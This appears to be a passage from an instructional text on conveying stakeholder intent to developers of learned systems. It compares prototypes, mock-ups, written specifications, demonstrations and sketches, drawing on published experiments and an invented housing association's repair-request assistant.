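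The researchers also analysed comments from half of the sessions. People who saw all three designs made less than half as many positive comments about each design as people who saw only that one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had three designs to talk about, and their positive comments across all three came to slightly more per person than in any group that saw a single design. The negative comments are stronger evidence, because people who saw only the timelines made about two each, while people who saw all three designs made nearly twelve each, including five about the timelines.

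People probably rate a design higher when they see it alone because they think its makers are committed to it and don't want to disappoint them. Tohidi and colleagues assume that the lower ratings are better informed, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't establish this. They also hoped that alternatives would inspire suggestions, but the number of substantial suggestions didn't change significantly. Stakeholders in such a session can tell a team what is wrong, but the team shouldn't rely on them to redesign the system.

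Alternatives may also help the people who make the designs. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) asked 33 people who were not professional designers to make a web advertisement for a student design magazine. Each person made five prototypes and a final version, with the same amount of time and critique. The serial group received a critique after every prototype. The parallel group made three prototypes before receiving any critique, then two more, then the final version.

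The researchers ran all 33 final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. Those from the parallel group attracted significantly more clicks per showing, and people who clicked on them stayed longer on the magazine's site. Four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals, who didn't know which group had made which advertisement, also rated the parallel group's advertisements higher. Outside raters found the parallel group's prototypes more varied. Nearly half of the serial group reported reacting badly to the critiques, compared with nobody in the parallel group.

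The campaign brought only 501 clicks, about 15 per advertisement, so the rank of any single advertisement means little. The experimenters also chose the critiques from a prepared list, and they necessarily knew which group each participant was in. But the clicks and the blind ratings agree, so chance or favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports a similar advantage in engineering tasks and finds that participants were largely unaware of it. A team may therefore benefit from alternatives even if it has never felt the need for them.

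None of these experiments involved a learned system, but their lesson probably applies to the parts of one that people can see and compare, such as two ways of ordering the same requests. In the invented association, the developer would draft several orderings before showing any, and collect comments on all of them before revising.

### What an ordinary mock-up leaves out

A wireframe of a ranked list doesn't show how a trained model would order next week's requests. Sample replies written by hand have the same problem. People naturally write good ones, so stakeholders approve an error-free system that nobody can build.

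Real outputs can hide mistakes as well if there are only a few of them. Suppose that a model gets a proportion $p$ of its outputs wrong, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen outputs contain no mistake is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With an error rate of 10% and six requests on the screen, the probability that stakeholders see no mistakes is 0.53. With an error rate of 5%, the team would have to show 59 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Few stakeholders will read 59 replies carefully, so the team needs another way to show them what the system would do when it goes wrong.

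### A person who plays the system

In a *Wizard of Oz* prototype, a person secretly or openly produces the responses the finished system would give. In the thermostat experiment, one experimenter ran the session while another played the "Computer", swapping paper menus and writing on laminated cards as participants touched them. Two rounds of pilot tests had shown that a single experimenter could not do both jobs.

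For a learned system, the difficulty is that the human player is too competent. A member of staff who plays the invented assistant will notice that a tenant mentions night feeds and conclude that there is a newborn in the flat. A model trained on 40 winter records may not. The simulation becomes more realistic if the team limits the player, as follows:

1. The player sees only the information that the model would receive, such as the text of the message, and not the tenant's history or a colleague's remarks.
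2. The player follows a written rule for ordering requests, even where common sense objects.
3. A second person inserts mistakes from a prepared list at a rate the team has fixed in advance.
4. Someone records each response and each moment at which a stakeholder hesitated, objected or asked for a reason.

The invented association should use past or made-up requests for this, because a live message about gas needs a real response. It should also tell participants, afterwards at the latest, that a person produced the replies.

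*Model Sketching* (Lam, Freitas and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that shows another limit of simulated systems. People tried to teach a simulated model what they knew, and naturally broke their knowledge down into concepts, relations between concepts, and rules. But no real model was applying those concepts, so they struggled to understand how such a model would work or how to express subtler knowledge. Wizard of Oz sessions suit questions about a system's role and its look and feel, but questions about implementation require a prototype that computes the answers.

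### Sample outputs with planned mistakes

The easiest way to show realistic behaviour in a static mock-up is to deliberately include mistakes that training could plausibly produce. Stakeholders would learn nothing useful from a reply full of spelling errors, for example, because a modern language model is unlikely to write one.

The team can find plausible mistakes in three ways. It can look for correlations in its data that might mislead a model, such as the link between heating and urgency in the invented winter records. It can ask experienced staff what new colleagues get wrong. It can also run any available model on old requests and keep the worst outputs, which are the most realistic mistakes if that model resembles the one the team will use.

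Stakeholders can then say how much harm each mistake would do and whether they would have caught it. A manager may accept ten clumsy replies a week but not one missed fire risk. This comparison helps the team specify the objective, because an objective that counts all mistakes equally would treat a clumsy reply as being as bad as a missed fire risk. The team should also tell stakeholders how often it expects each mistake, since a mock-up with one error among six requests could otherwise suggest that the system fails one time in six.

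### Quick models built from named concepts

Lam and colleagues developed *model sketching*, a faster way to build a working prototype. They observed that machine-learning developers soon become absorbed in technical details, such as the type of model and the measure of performance, before anyone has decided what the model should consider. Model sketching keeps their attention on that decision.

The developer names a *concept*, an understandable factor that is relevant to the decision, and gives a few examples to score. A general model with no special training for the concept then estimates how strongly the concept applies to each example. The ModelSketchBook tool used GPT-3 for text and CLIP, a model that relates pictures to words, for images. The developer combines several concepts into a small model, fits it to known ratings, checks where its predictions are wrong, and adds or removes concepts.

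A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine them. If $c_k(x)$ is the score of request $x$ on concept $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that concept, the urgency of the request is

$$u(x) = \sum_k w_k \, c_k(x).$$

In the invented association, a model could score each problem on two concepts, "heating fault" and "danger to health", and add the weighted scores. A burning fuse box scores 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second, while a lukewarm radiator scores 0.8 and 0.1. With weights of 0.7 for heating and 0.3 for danger, the radiator totals 0.59 and the fuse box 0.27. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the fuse box leads by 0.72 to 0.24. The two concepts nearly always rise together in the winter records, so fitting the model to those records could produce either set of weights. In a sketch, however, a repair worker can see the weights and object to them before anybody has written about a fuse box.

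Lam and colleagues tried the method with 17 machine-learning practitioners, who had to decide which internet memes a social media site should remove as hateful. Before they saw the tool, they proposed technical plans and estimated that building a model would take days to months. With the tool, all of them went beyond their first concepts, adding ones such as sarcasm to obvious ones such as racism. They also noticed inconsistent labels and kinds of harm that the data hardly covered. After 20 to 30 minutes, 14 of the 17 were satisfied with their models.

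Satisfaction is a weak measure, because a person can be satisfied with a model that is wrong. The participants were also developers, not the people affected by the decisions, so the study doesn't establish whether a tenant or a site moderator would find concepts equally natural. The list of missing factors and faulty labels is more useful for deriving an objective, because the team can act on it even if the sketch is inaccurate.

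A sketch also behaves differently from the system that follows it. The finished model may learn from raw text and use none of the named concepts, and the general model may score a concept badly, for example by rating a yellow boiler flame as harmless. The sketch records what people want the system to take into account, but it doesn't show whether the trained system will do so.

### A general model as a stand-in

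A team can now write instructions for a general language model, give it old requests and get a ranked list with draft replies within an hour. Unlike a drawing or a set of samples, this *prompted stand-in* responds to cases nobody prepared, so stakeholders can type in their own awkward requests and see what comes back.

Lam and colleagues object that such tools show inputs and outputs but hide the decision logic between them, which is what people most need to discuss at this stage. The team can prompt the model to explain its ranking, and the explanation may start a good conversation, but it may not match how the model produced the ranking.

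A second problem arises when the team plans to train a different system later. The stand-in has learned from its earlier training text that a burning smell means danger, so it will probably put the fuse box first. A small model trained only on the invented winter records may put the radiator first. Stakeholders would then approve behaviour that training on the association's own data can't reproduce. Before relying on the stand-in, the developer should ask which parts of its good behaviour the planned training would also produce.

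The gap is much smaller if the association keeps the prompted model as its product, which is now a realistic choice for such a task. The prototype is then evolutionary, and the product makes the same mistakes. Even so, stakeholders' approval covers only the version and prompt they tried, because a minor update can change behaviour that no instruction covered.

### How generative tools have changed the work

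The models that can stand in for a learned system can also build the screens and code around it. In *vibe coding*, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in 2025, a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. In May and June 2025, Li, Hou and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, engineers, product managers, researchers and founders about this practice for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025).

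The participants described four stages: setting up the context and developing ideas, having the tool generate a version, debugging it by hand, and testing and reviewing the result. They often returned to an earlier stage, for instance when they traced a fault to something missing from the original description. They reported faster iteration and said that people without programming skills could now contribute. They also reported unreliable code, trouble making small changes without affecting the rest of the code, and what the researchers call pseudo-productivity.

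The most relevant finding for a team that wants to learn about intent is that speed can conflict with reflection. Li, Hou and colleagues distinguish "intending the right design" from "designing the right intention". A tool that produces a working screen from one sentence helps with the first but may discourage the second, because the person never has to stop and ask whether the sentence described the right thing. In the invented association, the manager could have a polished complaints dashboard by lunchtime and still not know that late parts cause the complaints.

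All the participants had already used these tools, and the researchers recruited partly through communities devoted to them, so the sample probably leaves out people who tried the tools and gave up. Many participants used them mainly for personal projects or early prototypes. The tools have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, which should have reduced the complaints about unreliable code. But better code doesn't resolve the conflict between speed and reflection, and may make it worse.

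Other researchers have automated the step from written requirements to screens. Kolthoff's thesis covers methods for finding suitable screens in a large collection, generating new ones with language models, and checking whether a prototype implements the requirements. *Self-Elicitation of Requirements with Automated GUI Prototyping* (Kolthoff, Bartelt and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the systems, SERGUI, which lets customers start without an analyst. The customer describes a screen in words and chooses from matching examples, drawn from about 48,000 screens of existing mobile apps. GPT-4 then suggests features that the customer hasn't mentioned, and the system shows pictures of them when it can find any.

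Twelve people with technical training used SERGUI to prototype 72 screens for shopping, news and social apps. The system suggested ten features for each screen, and the participants judged about 64% of them relevant. For 69% of the relevant features, it found a suitable picture among its first 15 candidates. These figures are encouraging for an early test, but the participants were not customers with a real need, and people may judge a feature relevant without wanting it. A suggestion can remind people of something they forgot to say, but it can also create a wish they would not otherwise have had. A team can partly distinguish these cases by recording which requirements people raised themselves and which they accepted from a list.

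Requirements keep changing once prototyping starts, so a prototype soon no longer matches them. Kolthoff, Kretzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interlinking User Stories and GUI Prototyping*, mention an earlier study in which fewer than half of the later user stories could be traced fully to the initial ones. A user story is a short statement of what a certain kind of user wants to do. Their method converts a prototype screen into a text outline of its labels, buttons and fields, then uses a language model to check whether the outline fulfils each story. If it doesn't, the model proposes components to add. The thesis extends such checks to working applications, where an agent clicks through the screens to test a requirement.

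Kolthoff distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether the prototype matches the written requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether it meets people's actual needs. Automated checks do verification, so if the invented association never wrote down that tenants want a date they can rely on, a prototype without dates will pass. These interface checks also don't show whether a learned component ranks requests well.

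### What stakeholders are not told about a model prototype

Seeing a prototype work does not tell people what it can do reliably. *Proto-ML* (Coban, Perez and Lichter, 2026) collects evidence from earlier studies that stakeholders without technical training often lack basic information about machine-learning prototypes, such as how they work, which data and models they use, how far their results can be trusted, and why the developers made particular choices.

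This is partly because business and domain experts usually shape the definition of the problem at the start and return at the end to evaluate the prototype, while developers and data scientists do everything in between. If the developers try three target variables and drop two, the experts may never hear about it. Staff at the invented association, for example, might approve a ranking without learning that the developer had replaced "danger" with "repair cost".

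Proto-ML is a set of tools for filling these gaps. One draws a diagram of the steps in a prototype's code, with plain descriptions written by a language model. Another takes a snapshot whenever a developer runs a step, and keeps abandoned attempts as branches of a tree that others can explore. A third checks the prototype against quality criteria and the supposed interests of typical stakeholders. A fourth, which generates summary cards for different readers, was unfinished at publication.

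Five machine-learning practitioners said the diagram helped them understand code more quickly. Nobody has yet shown that it helps a tenant or a manager, the people the tools are meant to inform. Checking a prototype against descriptions of typical stakeholders can also miss the developer's misunderstandings, because the developer writes or selects those descriptions and may repeat the same misunderstandings in them.

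A small team can give people most of this information on one page attached to the prototype. For the invented association, the team would write that the ranking is based on 40 winter requests that staff had put in order, that nearly all the urgent ones concerned heating, that no tenant has rated anything, and that nobody has tested the ranking on summer faults. The team would also list the quantity the model predicts, which alternatives it rejected, and why.

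### When a prototype passes for a decision

People may treat a polished prototype as a settled plan. Tohidi and colleagues note that users rarely reject a design that has been prototyped and tested, and that testing usually leads to improvements to the same design. Lam and colleagues make a similar point about models, where the first definition of the problem often stays the same through every later revision. If the first prototype predicts complaints, the team may spend months improving those predictions.

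Generative tools make this more likely. A finished look used to take weeks of work, so it was some evidence that people had thought about the details. Now the tool may have filled them in. For example, a generated screen for the invented assistant might show a red badge for any request older than five days. After two meetings, everyone may assume that the five-day limit is the association's policy, even though nobody chose it.

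Designers often keep a prototype visibly rough to show that it is open to change. This works for boxes and buttons, but a language model's draft replies look finished from the first attempt. Their polite tone may also make the ranking above them seem more credible. The team can show the ranking alone and ask for objections before adding the replies.

It also helps to keep approval of a prototype separate from the decisions it contains. In the invented association, the decision log could include "The manager decided that a request older than five days gets a phone call", but not "the manager liked the second version". Anything the prototype shows that isn't in the log remains undecided, even if it looks convincing.

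### Three mock-ups for the invented association

The invented association's team now prepares three paper mock-ups. All three show the same six made-up requests, set in one week of October so that heating faults appear alongside other faults.

| Request | Mock-up A | Mock-up B | Mock-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning smell from the fuse box | 1 | Today | 3 |
| No heating, newborn in the flat | 2 | Today | 1 |
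| Damp bedroom, child with asthma | 3 | This week | 4 |
| Broken lock on a ground-floor window | 4 | This week | 5 |
| Lukewarm radiator | 5 | Later | 2 |
| Dripping tap, third message | 6 | Later | 6 |

Mock-up A ranks every request and gives a short reason for each rank, such as "fire risk". Its replies name a day for the visit. Mock-up B sorts the requests into three groups without ranking them within each group, and its replies offer a two-hour slot. Staff compare the two lists because they will work from them, and tenants compare the two kinds of reply, so the team can tell whether a preference concerns the list or the appointment.

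Mock-up C contains the deliberate error. It has the same layout as A, but it puts heating faults first, as a model trained on the winter records might. The error also changes the reply to the tenant who reported a burning smell. In A, the reply contains an instruction to stop using the electricity, an emergency number and confirmation that an electrician will come today. In C, she receives warm thanks for her message and an appointment on Thursday.

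The team varies the order in which people see the mock-ups, because anyone who has just studied A will find the mistake in C by comparison. Showing C first is a more realistic test, since on an ordinary morning staff will have no correct list to compare with the assistant's. The team tells everyone at the start that the lists may contain the kind of mistakes a trained system makes, and at the end identifies the mistake in C. The developer then stores C separately from the staff's records and marks it as wrong on every page, so that nobody later trains the assistant on it.

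## Whether prototypes convey intent better than written specifications

The invented housing association has now recorded its wishes in a written specification with a log of decisions, and in three mock-ups. The developer needs to know which to rely on for what. In an ideal experiment, stakeholders would convey the same wishes to some developers in writing and to others through prototypes, and researchers would check which of the resulting learned systems did what the stakeholders wanted. The closest evidence comes from software projects, robots that follow instructions, and experiments in which people teach each other.

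### Seven student teams build the same program

In 1982, seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) spent ten weeks building the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects with a published formula. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the results. Four teams had to write a requirements specification by week 3 and a design specification by week 6. The other three wrote neither, but had to demonstrate a prototype in week 5. The course leaders then tried every program and rated it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give these averages:

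| Teams | Size (program instructions) | Effort (hours) | Functionality | Robustness | Ease of use | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 3,391 | 584 | 6.08 | 5.13 | 3.25 | 3.71 |
| Prototyping | 2,064 | 325 | 4.78 | 3.89 | 4.67 | 4.89 |

*Specify First or Build First?*, a survey by Kwan and Berry, gives the rating scale as 1 to 7 and reverses the two groups' productivity. Mathiassen and colleagues are the safer source because one of them, Seewaldt, worked on the original experiment. Their figures are also consistent, since dividing size by effort gives the productivity they report, 5.8 instructions an hour for the specifying teams and 6.3 for the prototyping teams.

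The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code in about 45% less time, and their programs were easier to use and learn. The specifying teams' programs did more and were less likely to crash or lose data. The four ratings add up to almost the same total for both groups (18.17 and 18.23), so the better method depends on which qualities matter most.

The teams' attitudes to new features may help explain the difference in size. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would readily accept a new feature as one more sentence in the document, while a prototyping team would promise it only if there was time. Writing down a feature takes almost no effort, so a specification can fill up with features nobody would pay for. Building a prototype forces people to choose between features earlier, but they may drop something a stakeholder needed.

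Several features of the experiment make its results hard to interpret:

- The specifying teams had to write two documents that the prototyping teams did not, which accounts for some of their extra hours.
- They were also larger. Three of the four had three members, compared with one of the three prototyping teams. Per member, the prototyping teams' saving in effort falls from about 44% to 34%.
- The prototyping teams had more experience, with an average of 53 months of programming compared with 36, and 18 months of Pascal, the language they used, compared with 7.
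- About 70% of the code was for the user interface, which is easier to judge on a screen than in a document.
- The people who rated the programs had reviewed the teams' work during the course, so they knew which method each team had used.

The experiment measured the quality of the products, not how well anyone had conveyed their intent, and a program can be easy to use and still do the wrong job. The teams also took their calculations from a textbook, so there was no customer whose unclear wishes a prototype could help clarify. The experiment may therefore underestimate what prototypes contribute when stakeholders are unsure what they want.

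### Teams that used both methods

In 1990, five students at Aalborg University in Denmark worked in two teams to build the same program, and each team could mix specifications and prototypes. They followed Boehm's spiral model, which divides a project into cycles. In each cycle, the team sets its aims, identifies the uncertainties that most threaten the project, writes or builds something to reduce them, and plans the next cycle. For example, a team might build a prototype of a menu if it doubts that users will understand it, or write down how two components exchange data if it doubts that they will fit together.

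The two teams scored higher than either UCLA group on every quality, averaging 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. But they had better computers, graphical tools and fewer other courses, and they helped to design and evaluate the experiment. Two of the three people who rated their programs had supervised the teams. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing absolute scores and look instead at how the scores are distributed across the four qualities.

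One way to do this is to divide each rating by the group's total. Robustness makes up 28% of the total for both the mixed and the specifying teams, but 21% for the prototyping teams. Ease of use makes up 25% for the mixed teams, close to the prototyping teams' 26% and well above the specifying teams' 18%. By this measure, the mixed teams combined a strength of each method. They didn't match the prototyping teams on ease of learning, which makes up 21% of the total for the mixed teams, 20% for the specifying teams and 27% for the prototyping teams.

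Two teams are too few to establish a pattern. One produced 4.6 instructions an hour and the other 9.3, a far larger difference than the one between the two UCLA groups, so the choice of people may have mattered more than the choice of method.

Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggest that specifications and prototypes may succeed for the same reason, which is that a team using either one is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it implements the product. This could explain why the two UCLA groups' ratings had nearly equal totals, but not why their strengths were so different.

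### Evidence from working projects

Studies of companies also support early prototypes, although they depend on what the companies remembered or chose to report. MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, whose work Kwan and Berry summarise, studied 29 products from 17 internet software companies. Products that reached customers earlier for feedback were usually rated better by 14 industry observers. A later study of 29 projects, by MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues, linked early prototypes to higher productivity and fewer customer-reported defects. Projects with more complete requirements specifications were also more productive, but this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for other practices. Kwan and Berry criticise the later study for explaining too little of its statistical method.

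Defects and productivity are indirect measures of whether developers understood what people wanted. Fitzgerald and colleagues used a more direct measure, the number of questions developers asked the customer. At British Aerospace, two teams specified a gateway that decided whether to send messages along a secure or an insecure line. One team used ordinary methods, and the other also described the security functions in a formal notation, in which every statement has an exact mathematical meaning. The formal team asked about 60 questions and the ordinary team about 40. Based on the percentages in Kwan and Berry's survey, about eight of the formal team's questions concerned exceptional situations, compared with about three of the ordinary team's, and roughly 19 concerned data, compared with roughly 4.

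The formal notation probably made the engineers notice cases the customer hadn't mentioned, because they had to state what the gateway would do in each one. A prototype doesn't force anyone to do this, since it can work well on the cases people try. But only one team used each method, so the difference may come from the engineers themselves.

Proving that a precise specification is consistent doesn't show that it describes what its users need. King, Hammond and colleagues recorded how engineers found faults in a system that gives the operating limits for helicopters on ships. The engineers wrote the specification in a formal notation and proved that it was consistent. These proofs found 16% of all the faults. Tests of the complete system later found another 21.5%, and most of these came from mistakes in the requirements.

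In another project, the developer Lihua Ou spent almost five of her ten months writing the specification for a drawing program, instead of the two she had planned. She wrote it as a user's manual and went through eleven versions with Berry, who was her customer. The programming and testing then went so quickly that she finished on time and also produced a version for a second operating system. Berry already knew what he wanted because he had used earlier students' prototypes, so this success may not be due to the written specification alone. Even so, some of the revisions were extensive, which suggests that he and Ou had misunderstood each other badly. A user's manual is also more concrete than most specifications, since it describes what a person sees and does at each step.

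### Teaching by showing or telling

In teaching experiments, researchers can check directly what one person has conveyed to another. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) analysed 164 pairs of people who played ten rounds of a computer game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. The colour of a circle or square determined how many points it gained or lost. The teacher could see the value of every object. After each round, the teacher either sent a written message or replayed the round while the learner watched.

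Some teachers also saw the shapes and colours. The others saw only the values, so they couldn't refer to the features that the learner needed to recognise. The learners' average scores were as follows:

| Teaching method | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so the messages from teachers who saw only values didn't help on average. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't apply to the next round. Demonstrations worked about equally well in both conditions, because a teacher can play well without knowing how the objects look to the learner. Sumers and colleagues call demonstrations robust in this sense.

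They also found that demonstrations were unspecific. They used each learner's choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much the learner valued different features. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to collect circles in general, but didn't give enough weight to the most valuable colour. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 points and one was worth 2. Only the learners whose teachers could name the features gave the best combination of shape and colour its proper weight.

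Those teachers also left gaps. Many mentioned the most valuable circles immediately but explained late, or never, that triangles were worthless. A speaker can be precise about some things and omit others, and the listener may not realise that anything is missing. The speaker may not realise it either. Li and colleagues found that people overestimated how completely they had described their tastes.

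In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) then varied the difficulty of the rule. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and filled or hollow, and was worth plus or minus one point. The easiest rules depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". A harder rule was "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest rules involved all three features. After ten rounds, the learners in 208 pairs stated the value of each of the eight possible objects.

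The researchers measured difficulty by *Boolean complexity*, which is the number of times that the shortest logical formula for a rule has to mention a feature. It was 1, 4 or 6 in their experiment. Their published coefficients give the approximate advantage of words over demonstrations. For a rule of complexity $c$, the odds that a learner valued an object correctly were higher after written messages by a factor of

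$$\exp\big(2\,[\,0.38 + 0.11\,(c - 3.67)\,]\big).$$

This is about 1.2 for the easiest rules, 2.3 for the harder ones and 3.6 for the hardest. Learners did worse on the hardest rules with either method, so the 3.6 doesn't mean that words worked well there. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence was weak.

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the features from some teachers. This badly impaired teaching with words but had little effect on demonstrations. In three-quarters of the demonstrations, the teacher simply earned the highest possible score. Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that people choose more informative actions than this when they try to teach. With the harder rule, the demonstrators found the task easy but their learners found it difficult.

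This imbalance matters for learned systems. Staff in the invented association can easily supply another 40 records, but the developer then has to work out which rule they followed. Staff who write the rule themselves do more of that work. However, some of them may resemble the teachers who saw only values, or the vets who could recognise diabetes in a dog but not define it. Asking these staff for a written rule may produce a poor one, and a ranked example from them is more trustworthy.

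A human learner already shares a language with the teacher, which might explain the advantage of words. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) removed the shared language by using neural networks that had to develop their own code. A teacher network had access to the value of each colour and shape. It sent a student network either a message of ten symbols or two demonstrations, and the student then had to choose the best of three objects.

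With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better on new combinations of values. As the researchers increased the number of colours and shapes to six each, the invented language did better and the demonstrations did worse. A count of the possibilities suggests why. With $n$ colours and $n$ shapes, the teacher has $2n$ values to convey, but the number of different sets of three objects is

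$$\binom{n^2}{3}.$$

The number of situations rises from 84 to 7,140 as $n$ goes from 3 to 6, while the number of values only rises from 6 to 12. Two demonstrations therefore cover a rapidly shrinking share of the situations, but a message can still describe values that apply to all of them. The result depends on the limit of two demonstrations, and these small networks are very different from people with a repair queue. Still, it suggests that language's advantage for complicated rules doesn't come only from vocabulary that people already share.

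Current language models interpret language much better than those networks did, because they have learned human vocabulary from text. People can still use the same word with different meanings without noticing, as the manager and the staff of the invented association may with "urgent". The human experiments also allowed only one-way communication, so learners couldn't ask questions to clear up misunderstandings. In a real project they can, which should help with both methods.

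### Telling a robot what to do with words, photographs and sketches

Telling a robot to "put the utensils, the napkin, and the plate on the table" leaves their positions open. A photograph of the finished table shows the positions, but it also includes details the user doesn't care about, and somebody has to arrange the table first. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) instead trained a robot arm to work from a line drawing of the finished scene.

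To do this, they needed many recordings of successful tasks, each with a sketch of the goal. They produced the sketches in five steps:

1. They started with about 80,000 recordings from an earlier system, RT-1. In each one, a person had used virtual-reality equipment to guide a robot through a task, such as opening a drawer or moving a can.
2. They took the last camera image of each recording and treated it as the goal. Whatever the person had achieved became what the robot should try to achieve, so nobody had to describe the goals afterwards.
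3. They drew sketches of 500 of these images by hand, showing the table, drawers and relevant objects but leaving out the robot's arm.
4. They trained a network to turn photographs into sketches. It had already learned from 1,000 other images with five drawings each, and they trained it further on their 500. A second network tried to distinguish its sketches from human ones, which pushed it to draw more like a person. Where an image had several human drawings, the researchers also compared the sketch with the closest one, because people can draw the same scene in different ways.
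5. They applied this network to the end states of the recordings. To prepare the robot for different amounts of detail, they randomly used a plain sketch, a coloured sketch, a picture of the edges or the original photograph.

The robot's policy then learned to imitate the recorded actions. If $g^n$ is the goal picture for recording $n$, $o_t^n$ the camera image at time $t$, and $a_t^n$ the action that the person took, training maximises

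$$\sum_n \sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t^n \mid g^n, o_1^n, \dots, o_t^n\big).$$

Training makes the actions the person took more probable, given the goal and what the robot has seen so far, though in practice the policy used only the six most recent images. The researchers chose imitation partly because it is hard to define a reward that accurately measures how well a scene matches a sketch. A stakeholder's drawing can therefore guide behaviour without the developer turning it into a score, but only because the training data already shows people achieving similar results.

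They compared this policy with the original RT-1, which follows written instructions, and with a version that receives a photograph of the goal. Each condition below had 15 scenes. The error is the average distance, in pixels, between where the objects ended up and where they should have been. Excessive retrying means the robot kept picking things up and putting them down, sometimes undoing its own progress.

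| Condition | Words | Photograph | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one object near another | Error 5.43, retrying in 0% of runs | Error 3.89, retrying in 33% | Error 3.49, retrying in 6% |
| The same task with 5 to 9 distracting objects | Not tested | Error 7.95, retrying in 67% | Error 4.78, retrying in 13% |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar wording | Error 8.03, retrying in 40% | Not tested | Error 4.45, retrying in 13% |

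The photograph caused trouble because the policy tried to match every detail, including ones irrelevant to the task. When the researchers added objects that weren't in the photograph, the robot often handled the wrong ones. A sketch leaves out most irrelevant detail, and the policy usually ignored objects that weren't in it. Sixty-two people unfamiliar with the system also watched videos of the robot and rated its success from 1 to 7. In the cluttered scenes, they rated the sketch policy about 1.5 times as high as the photograph policy. When the wording was ambiguous, they rated the sketch policy more than twice as high as the policy that followed words.

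The two empty cells in the table matter because the experiments included conditions expected to be hard for photographs and for words, but none chosen because sketches might be at a disadvantage. A weakness in sketches still appeared in the ordinary tasks. The sketch policy did about as well as the others in five of six skills, but it largely failed to stand cans and bottles upright. It put them in the right place and stopped, so its position error was lower than that of RT-1, which did stand them up. Comparing the policies by position error alone would therefore favor the sketch policy despite this failure.

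The best results came from sketches that a person had traced over a photograph of the desired scene, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Traced sketches earned ratings of nearly 7, compared with about 4 for freehand drawings. A test with six other people showed that the tracer's style made little difference.

The comparison with words is more dated than the comparison with photographs. Some of the difficult instructions, such as "complete the rainbow", were hard because RT-1 had never learned such phrases. Robots built on large vision-language models, which learn from both pictures and text, probably understand many of them. But if there are two oranges on the table, even a robot with excellent language skills can't tell which one the user means by "move apple near orange" unless the user adds a description, points, draws or answers a question.

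A picture of the finished scene doesn't show how the robot should get there or what it must avoid on the way, such as carrying a full glass over a laptop. Gu and colleagues, whose work Sundaresan and colleagues discuss, used sketches in which a line over the image shows the path the robot should follow. This conveys more about the method but still doesn't show what is forbidden elsewhere. Sundaresan and colleagues expect future systems to combine language, sketches and other kinds of input so that each can clear up ambiguities in the others.

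### Choosing a medium for each kind of intent

These results don't support a general preference for prototypes or written specifications. They suggest choosing according to what the stakeholder wants to convey:

| Kind of intent | Main medium | Reason | Invented housing association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Sketch or mock-up | Positions are tedious to describe and easy to draw | A drawing puts the reason for each rank beside the request |
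| Tone | Sample outputs | People may recognise a considerate reply without being able to define one | Tenants mark two replies they like and one they find cold |
| Exceptions | Written rules | Rare cases may not appear in any example, and rules with several conditions are hard to infer | "If a tenant reports both a gas smell and a broken lift, send the gas emergency team first" |
| Prohibitions | Written rules | An example shows what someone did, but not what they must never do | "Never tell a tenant to repair an electrical fault" |
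| Priorities | Written rules and ranked cases | A ranking shows the order but not the reason, while words such as "serious" may be vague | "Danger to health comes before comfort", with the damp bedroom ranked above the lukewarm radiator |

The evidence is strongest for layout and for rules with several conditions. None of these experiments tested tone, so the recommendation for tone is an inference from the finding that demonstrations still work when the teacher can't name the relevant features.

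The recommendation for prohibitions also goes beyond the experiments, but the 2020 game shows why prohibitions are difficult to demonstrate. Triangles were worth nothing and squares cost points, so a good player had no reason to collect either, and a learner watching couldn't tell which was harmless and which was harmful. Similarly, the invented association's records contain no reply that tells a tenant to open a fuse box. A developer can't tell from them whether staff forbid that advice or never had a reason to give it.

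Using both media helps because they leave different questions open. Let $W$ be the set of objectives that fit the written rules, and $E$ the set that fit the approved examples. An objective that respects both must belong to

$$W \cap E,$$

which can't be larger than either set alone. "Heating first" and "danger to health first" both fit the invented winter records, but the written priority rules out "heating first". The rule doesn't settle whether a damp bedroom counts as a danger to health. The ranked example does, at least for a child with asthma.

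This reasoning assumes that the rules and examples are correct. If staff approve a mistaken example, adding it can exclude the objective they want. If the rules and examples both leave out tenants who report faults by phone, combining them won't reveal the omission. If no objective fits all the rules and examples, the team has found a contradiction that it might have missed by using only one or the other. This is useful, provided the developer doesn't settle it alone by choosing whichever version is easier to train.

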